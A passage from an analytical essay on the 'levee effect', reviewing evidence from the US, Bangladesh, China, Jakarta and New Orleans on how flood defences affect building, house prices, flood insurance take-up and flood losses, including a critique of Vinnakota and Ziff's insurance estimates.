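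The rise that Bradt and Aldy found would be only $7,500 to $10,000 on a $250,000 house. It may be small because the levees they studied removed less risk than Ferrybank's, or because insurance and disaster aid already covered much of the loss. Buyers may also have thought little about floods before the levee and so seen little reason to pay for protection. Some of the rise may reflect cheaper flood insurance rather than safety, since homes behind levees qualify for it, according to the 2023 draft.

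The fall in nearby prices suggests that at least some buyers pay attention to flood risk. Bradt and Aldy's draft also has suggestive evidence that households learn from living through recent floods how a levee has changed their risk. Insurance is a more direct sign of preparedness than price. Vinnakota and Ziff estimate that levee construction reduced insurance take-up by 61%, though a household whose risk has fallen may have good reason to drop its cover.

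House prices are also an indirect guide to exposure. A study of repeat sales follows existing homes, so it does not count new ones, although higher prices do give builders a reason to add them. When a safer location makes a house more valuable, most of the gain is in the land, which remains after a flood, and the cost of rebuilding the house does not change.

Nearby losses matter for every study that compares leveed land with its surroundings. If Bradt and Aldy had used those neighbouring homes as their comparison group, they would have reported a gain of between 4% and 9%, because the neighbours' loss would have counted as part of the levee's benefit. Studies of building face the same problem, because people are likely to build less in places that a levee has made wetter.

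In the 2023 draft, levees built since 1990 added $862 million to the value of the homes they protected but lowered the value of nearby homes by $631 million, almost three-quarters of the gain. About 30% of the projects reduced home values in a county other than the one they protected, and the protected county has little reason to count those losses. For most of the projects whose costs Bradt and Aldy could find, the costs exceeded the measured benefits, which did not include effects on the regional economy. White and Asian households became more likely to move in behind the levees, and Black households became more likely to move to areas where flood risk had risen.

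### Protected and unprotected banks of the Jamuna

A long embankment was built on the right bank of the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in the 1960s, but the left bank never got one. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (Ferdous, Wesselink and colleagues, 2019) compares the two banks to test whether the levee effect, which researchers had observed in rich countries, also occurs in a poor one. Bangladesh already had a well-known example in the village of Char Jabbar, where many people moved in behind new levees built in 1964. In 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. Unlike that single village, the Jamuna has an opposite bank without an embankment to serve as a comparison.

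Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, used census figures, satellite images and government records of deaths. Population density rose on both banks after 1961, but more on the protected one. As a check, they compared two more districts over about thirty years. Protected Shahjadpur had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was gaining 22 a year, compared with 1,100 and 10 a year in unprotected Nagarpur.

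In absolute numbers, Shahjadpur, the protected district, grew more than twice as fast as Nagarpur, but it also started with more people. These figures imply that Shahjadpur grew by about 62% over the thirty years, from roughly 1,070, and Nagarpur by about 38%, from roughly 800. Shahjadpur therefore ended up with almost a fifth more people than if it had grown at Nagarpur's rate (1.62 / 1.38 is a little under 1.2). Both growth figures cover the period after the embankment was built, so Shahjadpur may already have been growing faster before then.

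Population figures for Sirajganj and Gaibandha, two towns on the right bank, go back to before the embankment was built. The towns grew at similar rates until then, but Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. Ferdous and colleagues attribute this to Sirajganj's stronger defences. But the government strengthened the embankment there only in the 1990s, about thirty years after it was built. If the towns had already begun to diverge by then, the stronger defences may be partly a result of Sirajganj's growth.

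The study also compares deaths, which most research on building leaves out. In the flood of 2017, about 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The rates were 2 in the town of Sirajganj and 1 in the less protected town of Gaibandha. Water covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land (59% and 55%), so flood extent does not explain the difference. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that protection had made people complacent.

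However, the numbers of deaths are very small. The rates imply about three deaths in the protected rural area, which has about 111,000 people, and one or two in the unprotected one, which has about 146,000. They also imply about three deaths in Sirajganj and one in Gaibandha. A single capsized boat could produce such a gap. Gaibandha also has a higher literacy rate than Sirajganj, 75% against 63%, and Ferdous and colleagues call the differences in mortality limited and advise caution. Their evidence that protected places grew faster is considerably better than their evidence that people there were less prepared.

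### Rapid building behind weak defences in China

The clearest evidence against the idea that stronger protection attracts more building comes from the Chinese coast. In *Does flood protection affect urban expansion in the coastal flood-prone area of China?*, Wu and colleagues (2022) mapped urban land in 182 counties and similar units between 2000 and 2020, and grouped it by the size of flood that local defences are meant to hold back. Urban land grew fastest in the counties with the weakest defences.

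| Protection level | Urban land in 2000 | Urban land in 2020 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 years | 139 km² | 840 km² | 9.4% |
| 50 to 100 years | 600 km² | 2,042 km² | 6.3% |
| 100 to 200 years | 877 km² | 4,043 km² | 7.9% |
| 200 years or more | 1,710 km² | 4,794 km² | 5.3% |

The percentage in the first row is high largely because those counties had little urban land to begin with. Counties with defences below the 50-year level gained 701 km² of urban land, while counties with stronger defences gained about 7,700 km², more than nine-tenths of the total. Even so, the better-defended counties' share of all urban land fell from 96% in 2000 to 93%.

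Wu and colleagues compare counties with different defences, rather than the same county before and after a new seawall. Zhejiang and other provinces also strengthened their seawalls during those twenty years, so some of the protection may have arrived after the growth. The results therefore do not rule out that new seawalls attract building. Wu and colleagues did find that Chinese towns spread rapidly over flood-prone land without strong protection. In the weakly protected counties, about 40% of the new urban land was newly reclaimed from the sea, which suggests strong demand for land on the coast.

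Wu and colleagues write that reinforcing seawalls would further accelerate urban growth, and Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Coastal resilience* (2025) reports a similar caution from a newer study. This may be right, but the comparison between counties suggests the opposite. In the Chinese data, urban land in the flood-prone areas grew by 6.5% a year, to three and a half times its original area over the two decades, while the population there grew by only 1.8% a year, or a little over 40% in total. Exposure therefore rose far more when measured by land area than by population.

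Lin, McDermott and Michaels found a similar pattern along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States. Judging by the houses standing in 1990, builders had historically avoided places prone to flooding and rising seas. Between 1990 and 2010, however, they added about as many homes in those places as in safer ones, and in densely built coastal areas they added more. Lin and colleagues argue that moral hazard and poor information cannot easily explain this, and that people accept risky land to be near a city. If so, some of the building behind levees comes from the same demand and would have happened without the levees.

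### Jakarta's sea wall and Florida-style sewers

A levee effect can also occur when people stay where they are. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, studied a sea wall that the Indonesian government has proposed for its sinking, flood-prone capital. There is no record yet of building behind the wall, so Hsiao used a model in which developers and residents consider flood risk. In the model, they expect the government to defend the coast, so fewer of them move inland, even in the long run. A later version, *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation* (2024), describes this as a delay in migration. Incentives to settle inland reduce the problem in the model.

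This mechanism resembles the one in Kydland and Prescott's floodplain example, except that the houses are already there, so a count of new buildings could miss it. If the population of Jakarta's coast stayed the same for thirty years when people would otherwise have left, the wall would have had a large effect on exposure without any new houses being built.

Public works that don't hold back water can also encourage people to build in places that flood. Many homes on low-lying coasts, such as Florida's, have septic tanks, which can fail as the sea rises, and a local government may extend its sewers to replace them. *Sea Level Rise and Coastal Infrastructure* (Liao, Walls and DeAngeli, 2026) compared properties on either side of sewer service boundaries. Land with sewer access was worth 30% more per acre, and access led to more development exposed to flooding and rising seas.

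A false sense of security can hardly explain this result, because people are unlikely to think that a sewer will keep out the sea. Sewers attract building by making land more useful. New levees often come with roads, drains and sewers, so a study that compares leveed with unleveed land may overstate how much building the levee itself attracted.

### Size, timing and place

The American and Bangladeshi records mostly show that land behind levees fills faster than comparable land without them, although Ouazad and Kahn's two comparisons give different results for long-run population density. Where the extra growth can be expressed in houses or people, it is moderate. After thirty years, the protected Jamuna district had almost a fifth more people than it would have had with proportional growth, and at Georgic and Klaiber's rate a town like Ferrybank would have between 14% and 27% more houses.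 Growth on that scale would not cancel the benefit of raising a 100-year levee to a 200-year standard, because the loss per flood would have to double to do so. It could outweigh the benefit of a levee that had barely reduced the risk.

The effect appears to be strongest in a levee's early decades, but a levee's age is hard to separate from the calendar year. Bradt and Aldy's draft shows that USACE's levee construction peaked in the 1960s. As construction slowed, federal policy shifted from holding back floods to managing their consequences. By the time the new policies were in place, many levees were decades old and developers had probably built on much of the best land behind them. Regulation or a shortage of empty plots could explain the reversal that Ding and colleagues found. Comparing new and old levees in the same year, under the same rules, would help to distinguish between these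 explanations.

Differences between places are harder to explain. Ding and colleagues found a stronger effect in the central and western United States, while on the Chinese coast demand for land seems to have outweighed any difference in protection. A levee probably adds most to exposure where a growing city borders open floodplain that builders would otherwise avoid, and least where the land is already built up or people build with or without one.

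## When a levee breach does more harm than no levee

The extra building that researchers have measured behind levees is usually too small to raise average losses. A breach can still leave some people worse off than they would have been with no levee, even where nobody has built anything new. Water that bursts through a gap does more damage than a river that rises slowly over its floodplain.

### Fast, deep water on low ground

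An unprotected town usually floods from its lowest street upwards as the river rises. A levee keeps the streets dry until the river is well above them. If a gap opens at that point, water can pour through it at a speed of up to

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the river above the ground. With the river 3 metres above Ferrybank's streets, that is 7.7 metres a second, or about 17 miles an hour. The pressure of moving water on a wall grows with the square of its speed, so a house beside the gap may face almost sixty times the pressure of water moving at 1 metre a second. The water slows as it spreads, and a house a mile away may suffer only from the depth.

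Floodwater also stays longer behind a breached levee. On an open floodplain it drains back as the river falls, but behind a levee, the parts still standing hold it in. In New Orleans, much of which is below sea level, the floodwater of 2005 could not drain naturally, according to the Department of the Interior's *Water Resources*. Nelson, Ehrenfeucht and Laska report that it stood for up to six weeks in many areas and was 10 to 15 feet deep in some places.

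The harm also depends on how people have prepared. Where floods are frequent, owners have good reason to put houses on piers, which let a foot of water pass under the floor. The same foot of water enters a house on a concrete slab at street level, and raising that house later is difficult and expensive. People who have never seen their street flood also have less practice judging when to leave and what to carry upstairs.

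A levee can increase the risk to houses at the edge of the old floodplain. Suppose that one Ferrybank house is just above the reach of a natural 200-year flood, so that without a levee it has a 0.5% chance of flooding each year. The levee narrows the river and raises its floods by a metre or more. If the levee then fails in a 100-year flood, the raised water may reach that house. In that case, its yearly chance of flooding doubles to 1%, while the chance for a house on the lowest street falls from 10% to 1%. How much the risk rises depends on how long the flood lasts and how wide the breach is, because the river drops as water escapes through the breach.

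### Sny Island on the Mississippi

Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, looked for houses like this in the Sny Island levee system, which covers 459 square kilometres. They simulated floods across the floodplain with return periods of 2, 5, 100 and 400 years, with and without the levees. They also modelled levee failures, and then estimated the damage to buildings and farms.

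The levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to agriculture and to a small number of low-lying properties. But up to 31% of homes, 22% of commercial buildings and 8% of farm buildings have a higher average loss with the levees than without them. These buildings tend to be at the edge of the floodplain. The levees raise flood levels by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres, and by as much as 2.4 metres in places.

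The extra losses to all these buildings total only $562,500 a year, about 1% of the damage that the levees prevent. So the district as a whole is far better off with the levees, although nearly a third of its households may not be. This result is separate from the levee effect because it compares the same buildings with and without levees, and doesn't depend on anyone moving in or becoming careless. The dollar figures are probably rough, since an average yearly loss has to cover floods of every size, and Pinter and colleagues modelled only four, with none between the 5-year flood and the 100-year flood.

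UC Davis, in its announcement of the study, attributed the higher losses to the catastrophic nature of levee failure, but the paper attributes them to the combination of failures and higher water. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a stronger levee on the same line would fail less often but would still raise the river. Moving the levee back from the bank would give the river more room.

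The $562,500 leaves out people on the other side of the river. In the simulations, the town of Hannibal, Missouri, gets up to 8 feet of additional water. St. Louis Public Radio's *How overbuilt levees are raising flood risks in northeast Missouri* (2018) reported that residents of three Missouri counties had formed a group, Neighbors of the Mississippi, to demand lower levees. Some of them accuse the Sny district of raising its levees above government-authorised heights. According to PreventionWeb, a $500,000 computer model built by USACE gives their suspicions some support. If the neighbours' losses are large enough, the levees could do the region more harm than good while still greatly benefiting the Sny's farmers.

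Pinter suggests building levees only where the property they protect is concentrated, valuable and already there. Pinter thinks downtown Sacramento meets this standard but Natomas does not. The Sny, with its scattered farm buildings, seems a doubtful case despite the $51 million. In 1965, the dense old city of New Orleans easily met the standard, but the large areas of empty wetland around it did not.

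### New Orleans from Betsy to Katrina

Kates, Colten and colleagues (2006), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, count 27 major river and hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years, or about one every 11 years. After each one, the city rebuilt, often expanded, and designed its next defences around the last storm. The early city stood mostly on the higher ground along the Mississippi. In the twentieth century, better drainage dried out the mucky land north towards Lake Pontchartrain, and suburbs spread onto it. A hurricane damaged some 25,000 buildings in 1915, and another sent water over the lakefront levees in 1947.

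Hurricane Betsy struck in September 1965, destroying 27,000 houses and displacing more than 300,000 people. The next month, Congress authorised the Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project. USACE had finished the plan three years earlier, but Betsy hastened the project. According to *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), a history that USACE commissioned after Katrina, engineers chose the Standard Project Hurricane as the storm the project should withstand. This was the most severe storm they considered "reasonably characteristic of the region", and they estimated that one would strike the area about once in 200 years.

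When the planners compared the project's costs with the damage it would prevent, they included some damage to buildings that did not yet exist, which the rules of the time allowed. Some local governments, especially St. Bernard Parish, also agreed to pay part of the cost because of the expected growth. (A parish is Louisiana's version of a county.) Kates and colleagues likewise write that the government used benefits from new development to justify the project.

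The project might have passed its cost-benefit test even without future building, however. The planners estimated benefits at 14 times costs for most of the project, so existing buildings alone would have justified it unless future ones made up more than 93% of the benefits. For the Chalmette area, mainly in St. Bernard, the ratio was 4 and the threshold was 75%. But these ratios are averages, and a levee around empty wetland might have failed the test by itself and passed only because planners bundled it with the levees that protected the old city.

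The new levees doubled the protected area, and suburbs spread into it between 1965 and 2000. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful federal spending, points out in *Katrina's Costly Wake* that most of the buildings in New Orleans East did not exist when Betsy hit. The group accuses USACE of running levees into untouched wetlands specifically to encourage development.

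USACE explained the growth differently. In 1977, its *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1978 Civil Works Budget* listed added development and higher land values among the reasons that the project's benefits had risen. But its *Lake Pontchartrain, LA., and Vicinity* (1983) reported little evidence that the levees were attracting development or making it denser. The main reason it gave was that there was hardly any safer land nearby, which implies that people would have built on risky land anyway. This is plausible for suburbs on land that the city had drained long before, but less plausible for wetlands that needed both levees and pumps before anyone could live there.

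USACE had expected the project to take 13 years and cost $85 million. Lawsuits, inflation, and disputes with local agencies delayed it, and by 2005 USACE expected to finish in 2015 at a cost of about $738 million, according to GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers*, testimony from Congress's audit office. People therefore lived behind an incomplete system for decades.

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. Up to 14 inches of rain fell in 24 hours, and the city's pumps failed. The storm surge, seawater that a hurricane drives ashore, opened about 50 breaches in the levees and floodwalls. Water covered about 80% of the city, to depths of up to 5 metres. About 1,570 Louisianans died, most of them city residents. Kates and colleagues put the city's financial loss at $40 billion to $50 billion, including emergency aid. Federal figures in Quigley (2007) show serious damage to 56% of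 the city's 188,251 occupied homes.

### False security or a false rating

Kates et al. and Burby both attribute the disaster to protection that encouraged people to move into danger. Kates et al. see it as part of a long pattern in which societies reduce the harm from fairly frequent events but become more vulnerable to rare ones. Burby adds a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting vulnerability even though their own citizens suffer most in a disaster.

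Some of the walls broke in conditions they should have withstood, which is the first difficulty with this reading. Water ran over the top at most of the 50 breaches, but Woolley and Shabman list four that opened before the water reached the top of the wall: one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* likewise attributes the downtown flooding to walls and foundations that gave way before the storm exceeded what they were designed to withstand.

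USACE had wanted gates at the mouths of the London Avenue and Orleans Avenue drainage canals to keep the surge out. The local levee district preferred higher walls along the banks so that it could keep pumping rainwater into the lake during a storm, and in the early 1990s Congress sided with the district. That decision exposed miles of additional wall to the surge. USACE had also concluded from a 1985 load test that it could save money by driving the steel sheets under such walls less deeply, without making the walls less reliable. Woolley and Shabman found no evidence that anyone had fully considered the combined effect of the two decisions. Investigations have disagreed about how much each error mattered.

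On the eastern side of the city, Katrina did exceed the design. The surge there reached 18.7 feet, while the 1962 plan's highest surges were 13 feet for the Standard Project Hurricane and 15.2 feet for the worst hurricane the planners thought possible. Woolley and Shabman doubt that the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if USACE had built and maintained it exactly as intended. Engineering failure was therefore only part of the cause of the disaster.

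The official rating was also wrong because of mistakes about the hazard and the height of the walls. USACE measured heights from a national reference level that it took to be local sea level, but the sea at New Orleans was about a foot higher. The ground was also sinking, and in 1985 USACE decided to keep using old survey marks for the unfinished parts of the project because it could not afford to rebuild the finished parts to match new ones. The weather service published a more severe version of the Standard Project Hurricane in 1979, but USACE kept using the old one.

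By the early to mid-1990s, the New Orleans office of USACE knew in general terms that the finished project would fall short of its authorised standard. Yet USACE continued to promise protection from the Standard Project Hurricane in its yearly budget statements to Congress. It added only after 2003 that land loss and settlement might have weakened the project. A family that believed it had 200-year protection may therefore have trusted the government rather than grown complacent. Woolley and Shabman suggest that disclosing the shortfall might have changed decisions about building, pumps and evacuation, even if nobody had raised the walls.

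### Who stayed, and who had moved in

Lack of transport and poor health, rather than a false sense of security, could explain why most of the people who stayed in the city for Katrina did not follow the order to leave. As many as a million people in the metropolitan area may have left in the two days before the storm. About a quarter of the city's residents, or roughly 109,000 people, stayed. Before Katrina, planners had estimated that 130,000 residents had no car, were housebound or were in hospitals and care homes, though this group was not identical to the group that stayed. The dead were mainly old or infirm.

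People had heard reassurance, but in the previous four years scientists and journalists had also warned repeatedly that a catastrophic hurricane would eventually hit the city. In the socio-hydrological model of 2015, memory halves about every twelve years, so only 9% of the memory of Betsy would have remained by 2005. The evacuation suggests that a recent warning can partly make up for lost memory, at least when a storm is already on its way.

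There is less evidence on insurance. Kates and colleagues expected federal grants and flood insurance payments to provide "significant, but not sufficient" money for rebuilding. This suggests that many owners had too little insurance or none, but it doesn't suggest that the levees were the reason. The cost of insurance is an obvious alternative explanation, since so many of the city's households were poor.

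The levees did not lead to overall population growth in New Orleans, which peaked at 627,525 people in 1960 and had fallen to 437,186 by July 2005, a drop of about 30%. Exposure could still grow in the low-lying areas because residents and buildings had spread out, and some of the new suburbs were in neighbouring parishes. Without the project, the city might have shrunk faster, as Hsiao's model predicts for Jakarta without a sea wall.

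St. Bernard Parish joined the same project hoping for growth that never came, and in 1996 Congress excused it from paying the rest of its share. New Orleans East and St. Bernard both got levees, but suburbs were built only in New Orleans East, so a levee alone was not enough to bring development.

The inequality from the models gives a rough test of whether the project did more harm than good. Katrina seriously damaged about 105,000 homes in the city, almost four times as many as the 27,000 that Betsy destroyed. Hurricanes had caused severe flooding or damage in 1915, 1947 and 1965, or about once every 20 years. If each such storm would have done about as much damage as Betsy without the project, then the project raised average losses only if its yearly chance of a Katrina-sized failure was above about 1 in 80. It more than halved average losses if that chance was the advertised 1 in 200,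 but roughly doubled them if it was 1 in 40, the rate implied by one failure in the forty years after Betsy.

Those numbers are very crude. Seriously damaged houses are not always destroyed, the two counts may cover different areas, and a few storms give a poor estimate of yearly probabilities. But the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the reliability of the walls, which the official rating was wrong about.

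A history of New Orleans, however complete, can show how levees end in disaster but not how often they do. Researchers study the city closely because its defences failed, and they write far fewer papers about towns whose levees held. New Orleans's planning records reveal that officials were counting on future houses before anyone built them, which a land-use map could not show. Likewise, if the simulation is right, one district on the Mississippi shows that a levee can raise the risk to some of the homes behind it, but it cannot give the share of such homes nationwide.

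### The rebuilt system

USACE quickly restored the broken levees, then built a much stronger system of levees, floodwalls, gates and pumps around the city. It cost $18.2 billion in 2020 dollars, according to CPRA (2025), Louisiana's coastal authority. Gates now keep the surge out of the drainage canals. Engineers have also armoured the backs of many levees and walls, so they are less likely to wash away and breach if a storm exceeds the design and water runs over them.

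Congress asked for protection against a 100-year storm. The Lens' *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014) noted that this is a weaker standard than the one Congress had ordered in the 1960s. Under the stated standards, the chance of a flood beyond the design during a 30-year mortgage rose from 14% to 26%. New Orleans is still probably much safer than it was in 2005, because the old rating was wrong and the new walls are sturdier.

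Kates and colleagues warned that a stronger system could set off another round of development and increase the potential for catastrophe. In 2009, Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, predicted that better levees would encourage building on the West Bank, across the Mississippi from the old city, much of which was still pasture, woods and wetland. This prediction doesn't show that the building happened, and the city had fewer people to house after the storm.

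The new system is sinking too. USACE finished it in May 2018 and warned 11 months later that the system would stop providing adequate protection, possibly as early as 2023, because the ground was subsiding and the sea was rising (Brasuell, 2019, *$14 Billion New Orleans Flood System*). USACE now plans to raise the levees repeatedly over 50 years, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. Outside the walls, the marshes that weaken storm surges are deteriorating, and Louisiana cancelled a major project to restore them in July 2025, according to Scientific American.

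Officials now describe the New Orleans levee system differently. The old project had "hurricane protection" in its name, and the new one is a "risk reduction system" that provides a "100-year level of risk reduction". In a foreword to Woolley and Shabman's history, USACE's leaders also promised to share information openly about residual risk and to reassess the consequences of flooding as populations change. The new wording is more honest because it does not imply that the city is safe. But "100-year" still leaves out the chance that a wall fails in a smaller storm, and how deep the water would be in a particular street. The 100-year level also holds only for a limited time. Someone who takes out a 30-year mortgage in New Orleans in 2026 will be paying it until 2056, and their protection by then will depend on whether USACE raises the levees on time.

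## Insurance records when a US levee is accredited

FEMA accredits a levee only if it meets the 100-year standard, the same one Congress chose for New Orleans after Katrina. Accreditation changes the flood map without changing the levee or the river. The map determines who has to buy flood insurance and how builders have to build, and for decades it also largely determined the price of insurance. A town often gets its levee several years before it gets the new map, so researchers can use insurance records to tell whether people respond to the levee or to the rules.

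### From an engineer's certificate to a new map

A levee's owner or the local government must apply for accreditation. Federal rule 44 CFR 65.10 sets the conditions, including minimum requirements for operation and maintenance. According to FEMA's *Meeting the Criteria*, the applicant must supply evidence, certified by a registered professional engineer, that the levee system should hold back the 100-year flood. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mapping of areas protected by levee systems*, FEMA recognises only levees that "meet, and continue to meet" its standards, so a levee can lose its accreditation if the owner neglects it.

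If FEMA accepts the evidence, it issues a Letter of Map Revision, which redraws the area's flood map. The land behind the levee moves from the Special Flood Hazard Area to Zone X. FEMA's guidance page on levees, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, calls such land a "moderate-hazard zone". In Fargo, North Dakota, a 1978 map put one part of the city in the Special Flood Hazard Area, and a 2015 revision moved land there to Zone X because of an accredited levee.

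The move ends two obligations. The first is to carry flood insurance for the life of any loan that is federally backed or comes from a federally regulated lender. The second is to follow the building rules for the Special Flood Hazard Area. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* explains that communities in the program, which sells most American flood insurance, must adopt FEMA's map and regulate building in that area. Their rules must include a requirement that builders raise new houses to the level of the 100-year flood. Once FEMA accredits Ferrybank's levee, a developer can put new houses on slabs at street level, unless the town keeps a stricter rule of its own.

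In May 2023 the National Levee Database listed 17% of its 6,878 levee systems as accredited and 76% as not accredited, with the rest in other categories or unknown. These percentages count a short bank around a few farms the same as the levee around a city, so they don't show what share of people live behind accredited levees.

### A line at 1%

Congress created the insurance programme in 1968 and added the mandate in the early 1970s. The mandate has to either apply to a house or not, but the chance of flooding falls gradually as the ground rises away from a river. The programme used the edge of the 100-year flood as the cutoff. FEMA also set its prices by flood zone, so the same line affected what people paid.

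The line reflects how often land floods but not how deeply. It still sorts houses fairly well on an open floodplain, where the lowest ground floods both most often and most deeply, but it does not do so behind a levee. For example, three houses might each be worth $250,000 with their contents. Two are on an unprotected slope, where a flood would bring a few inches of water and destroy 5% of their value. The first is just inside the line, with a 1.1% yearly chance of flooding and an average loss of about $140 a year. The second is just outside, with a 0.9% chance and an average loss of about $110. The third is on Ferrybank's lowest street, behind the accredited levee. Its yearly chance of flooding is also about 1%, but the water would be deep and destroy 40% of its value, so its average loss is $1,000 a year. Only the first house's owner has to buy insurance.

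Bradt, Kousky and Wing found in *Voluntary Purchases and Adverse Selection in the Market for Flood Insurance* that almost a third of all claims between 1978 and 2019 came from outside the Special Flood Hazard Area, partly because the maps often leave out flooding caused by rain.

In 2019, take-up was an estimated 48.3% inside the line and 2.2% outside it. People inside the line generally face more danger, so more of them would buy insurance even without a mandate. This gap therefore doesn't show how far take-up behind Ferrybank's levee will drop when the map changes. To find the effect of moving the line, a researcher has to follow the same places over time.

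### Take-up before and after the levee

The National Levee Database does not record when FEMA accredited each levee, so Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, searched FEMA's map revision letters for references to levees and matched the letters to levees, partly by hand. They then calculated flood insurance take-up in each town between 1980 and 2022 by dividing the number of federal flood policies by the number of homes.

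The researchers compared towns that had just gained a levee with towns whose levees came at least four years later. Because every town eventually got a levee, this comparison removes many of the differences between places that build levees and places that never do. The main analysis covers the three years before and the three years after each levee was completed.

After construction, insurance take-up fell by 1.6 percentage points from a starting level of 8%, a drop of 20%. The two groups of towns had followed similar trends before construction. The estimate has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no fall to a fall of about 3 points.

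Some homeowners in Ferrybank probably gave up their insurance when take-up fell from 8% to 6.4% over three years. Take-up can also fall without anyone cancelling a policy, if new uninsured houses are built, but few towns grow fast enough for that to explain the whole drop. If 32 of Ferrybank's 400 houses were insured at the start, the town would have to grow by a quarter, to 500 houses, for the same 32 policies to amount to 6.4%.

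Insurance take-up was 0.9 points lower after accreditation, but it had already been falling, probably because the levees had been built a few years earlier. To separate the two effects, Vinnakota and Ziff estimated them together for 40 levees whose construction and accreditation dates they knew. Vinnakota (2024) repeated the analysis in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*, a dissertation that includes a revised version of the paper, and added controls for the time since accreditation.

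| Change in take-up, in percentage points | 2023 paper | 2024 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, 165 levees (starting level 8%) | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Construction, 40 levees (starting level 5.1%) | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Accreditation, 40 levees (starting level 5.1%) | +1.7 | +2.4 |

The 2023 abstract reports no further change after accreditation, because an increase of 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.4 could easily be chance. The dissertation concludes that construction cuts take-up by up to 60% and that accreditation recovers 40%, leaving a net fall of 16%. Dividing the estimates by the starting level gives a fall of 63% and a recovery of 47%, which accounts for the 16%. The 60% is close to the 61% cited earlier with the evidence on house prices.

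Both conclusions come from the same 40 levees and differ because the method changed. Even in the dissertation, the accreditation effect is significant only at the 10% level, and Vinnakota gives no margin of error for the net fall. The construction effect is better established because it appears in both samples. It is still unclear whether accreditation raises take-up or does not change it.

### Does lifting the mandate cause the gap?

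In Vinnakota and Ziff's records, insurance take-up drops when a levee is finished, and the later change to the map brings no clear further fall. This suggests that people behind levees don't lack insurance mainly because accreditation cancels their duty to buy it, since take-up should then drop when the map changes. The loss of that duty is the common explanation, and Longenecker gives it as the reason that homes behind levees became more vulnerable.

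People can drop their flood insurance while the mandate is still in force because lenders enforce it unevenly and it does not apply to owners without a mortgage, who made up more than a third of American homeowners in 2019. Owners who were already free to go without insurance could respond to the levee as soon as it was built.

The 20% estimate is not enough by itself, because some maps will have changed during the three years it covers. Where both dates are known, FEMA accredited more than half of the levees within five years of construction. The case against the common view therefore depends on the 40 levees, for which the uncertainty is large. In the 2023 estimate, accreditation could have lowered take-up by as much as 1 percentage point, which would be a fifth of the policies in those towns, or raised it by more than 4 points.

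Accreditation also lowered the price of insurance when it ended the mandate, but the lower price probably hid little of the effect of ending the mandate. According to the dissertation, average premiums fell by about $100 from $1,096, or 9%. Bradt and colleagues estimate that the number of buyers rises by about 0.3% for each 1% fall in price, so a 9% cut would add only about 3% to the number of policies, or 0.15 percentage points.

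By the same arithmetic, premiums would have had to fall by roughly 70% to explain the dissertation's increase of 2.4 points. The actual cut was much smaller, although Vinnakota attributes the increase to price. Some owners whose property was remapped into Zone X may have received cuts of that size, since the average also includes neighbours whose zone did not change. If they did not, much of the estimated increase is probably due to chance.

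Vinnakota also describes a 2011 study of St. Louis by Carolyn Kousky, which found lower flood insurance take-up near levees, even though homes there tend to be near rivers, where one would expect people to buy more insurance. The finding is consistent with owners responding to a levee's construction, but also with owners keeping their insurance until FEMA accredited the levee and only then dropping it.

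### Good and bad reasons to drop insurance

Even if the levee causes the fall, that doesn't mean the owners are complacent. Suppose a Ferrybank family paid a subsidised premium of $2,000 a year before the levee was built, to cover an average loss of $5,000. The finished levee cut the average loss to $1,000, but under the old pricing the premium stayed at $2,000 until FEMA changed the map. If the family dropped its policy in those years, it was declining to pay twice what the insurance was worth on average. If it then bought a cheaper policy after accreditation, its records would match the pattern in the dissertation.

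But a flood that tops the levee would cost the family about $100,000, twice as much as a flood did before. Most American homeowners have too little saved to rebuild after a disaster, and Bradt and colleagues report that federal grants to households, where available, average only a few thousand dollars. A fairly priced policy is therefore well worth having behind a levee. Take-up figures alone cannot show how many owners dropped their insurance because it was overpriced and how many because they believed they could no longer be flooded.

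### What the sample covers, and the $1.9 billion

The 165 levees studied are 2.4% of those in the national database. The database gives a construction year for only 24% of its levees, and Vinnakota and Ziff could find an accreditation year for just 3%. The levees they studied also tend to be newer and stronger. They date from 1995 on average, compared with 1965 for all levees with a known date. Where engineers have assessed them, they hold back roughly a 100-year flood, compared with a 40-year flood in the database as a whole. Vinnakota expects people to respond more to a stronger levee, and so treats the estimates as an upper bound for levees in general.

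The response among people directly behind these levees may be larger than the estimate, because the analysis includes a whole town if any part of it lies behind the levee. If a quarter of the homes are behind the levee and nobody else changes their behaviour, a fall of 1.6 points across the town means a fall of 6.4 points behind the levee. Three years is also a short time to observe complacency, which may grow as memories of the last flood fade.

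Vinnakota and Ziff also estimated that levees had reduced household spending on flood insurance by $1.9 billion. That figure appears to be a mistake. They multiplied 8.6 million households by a premium of about $1,100 and a fall in take-up of 0.20, or 20 percentage points, but take-up was only 8% to begin with. Their own estimate of a 1.6-point fall gives a total of about $158 million.

The dissertation replaces the total with a figure of $183,325 per mile of levee. It counts only the homes in leveed areas, about 206,000, which is more sensible than counting whole towns. However, it uses 0.20 again. A fall of 1.6 points would give about $19,000 per mile, or more if the response was concentrated behind the levee.

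### Prices that count the levee's remaining risk

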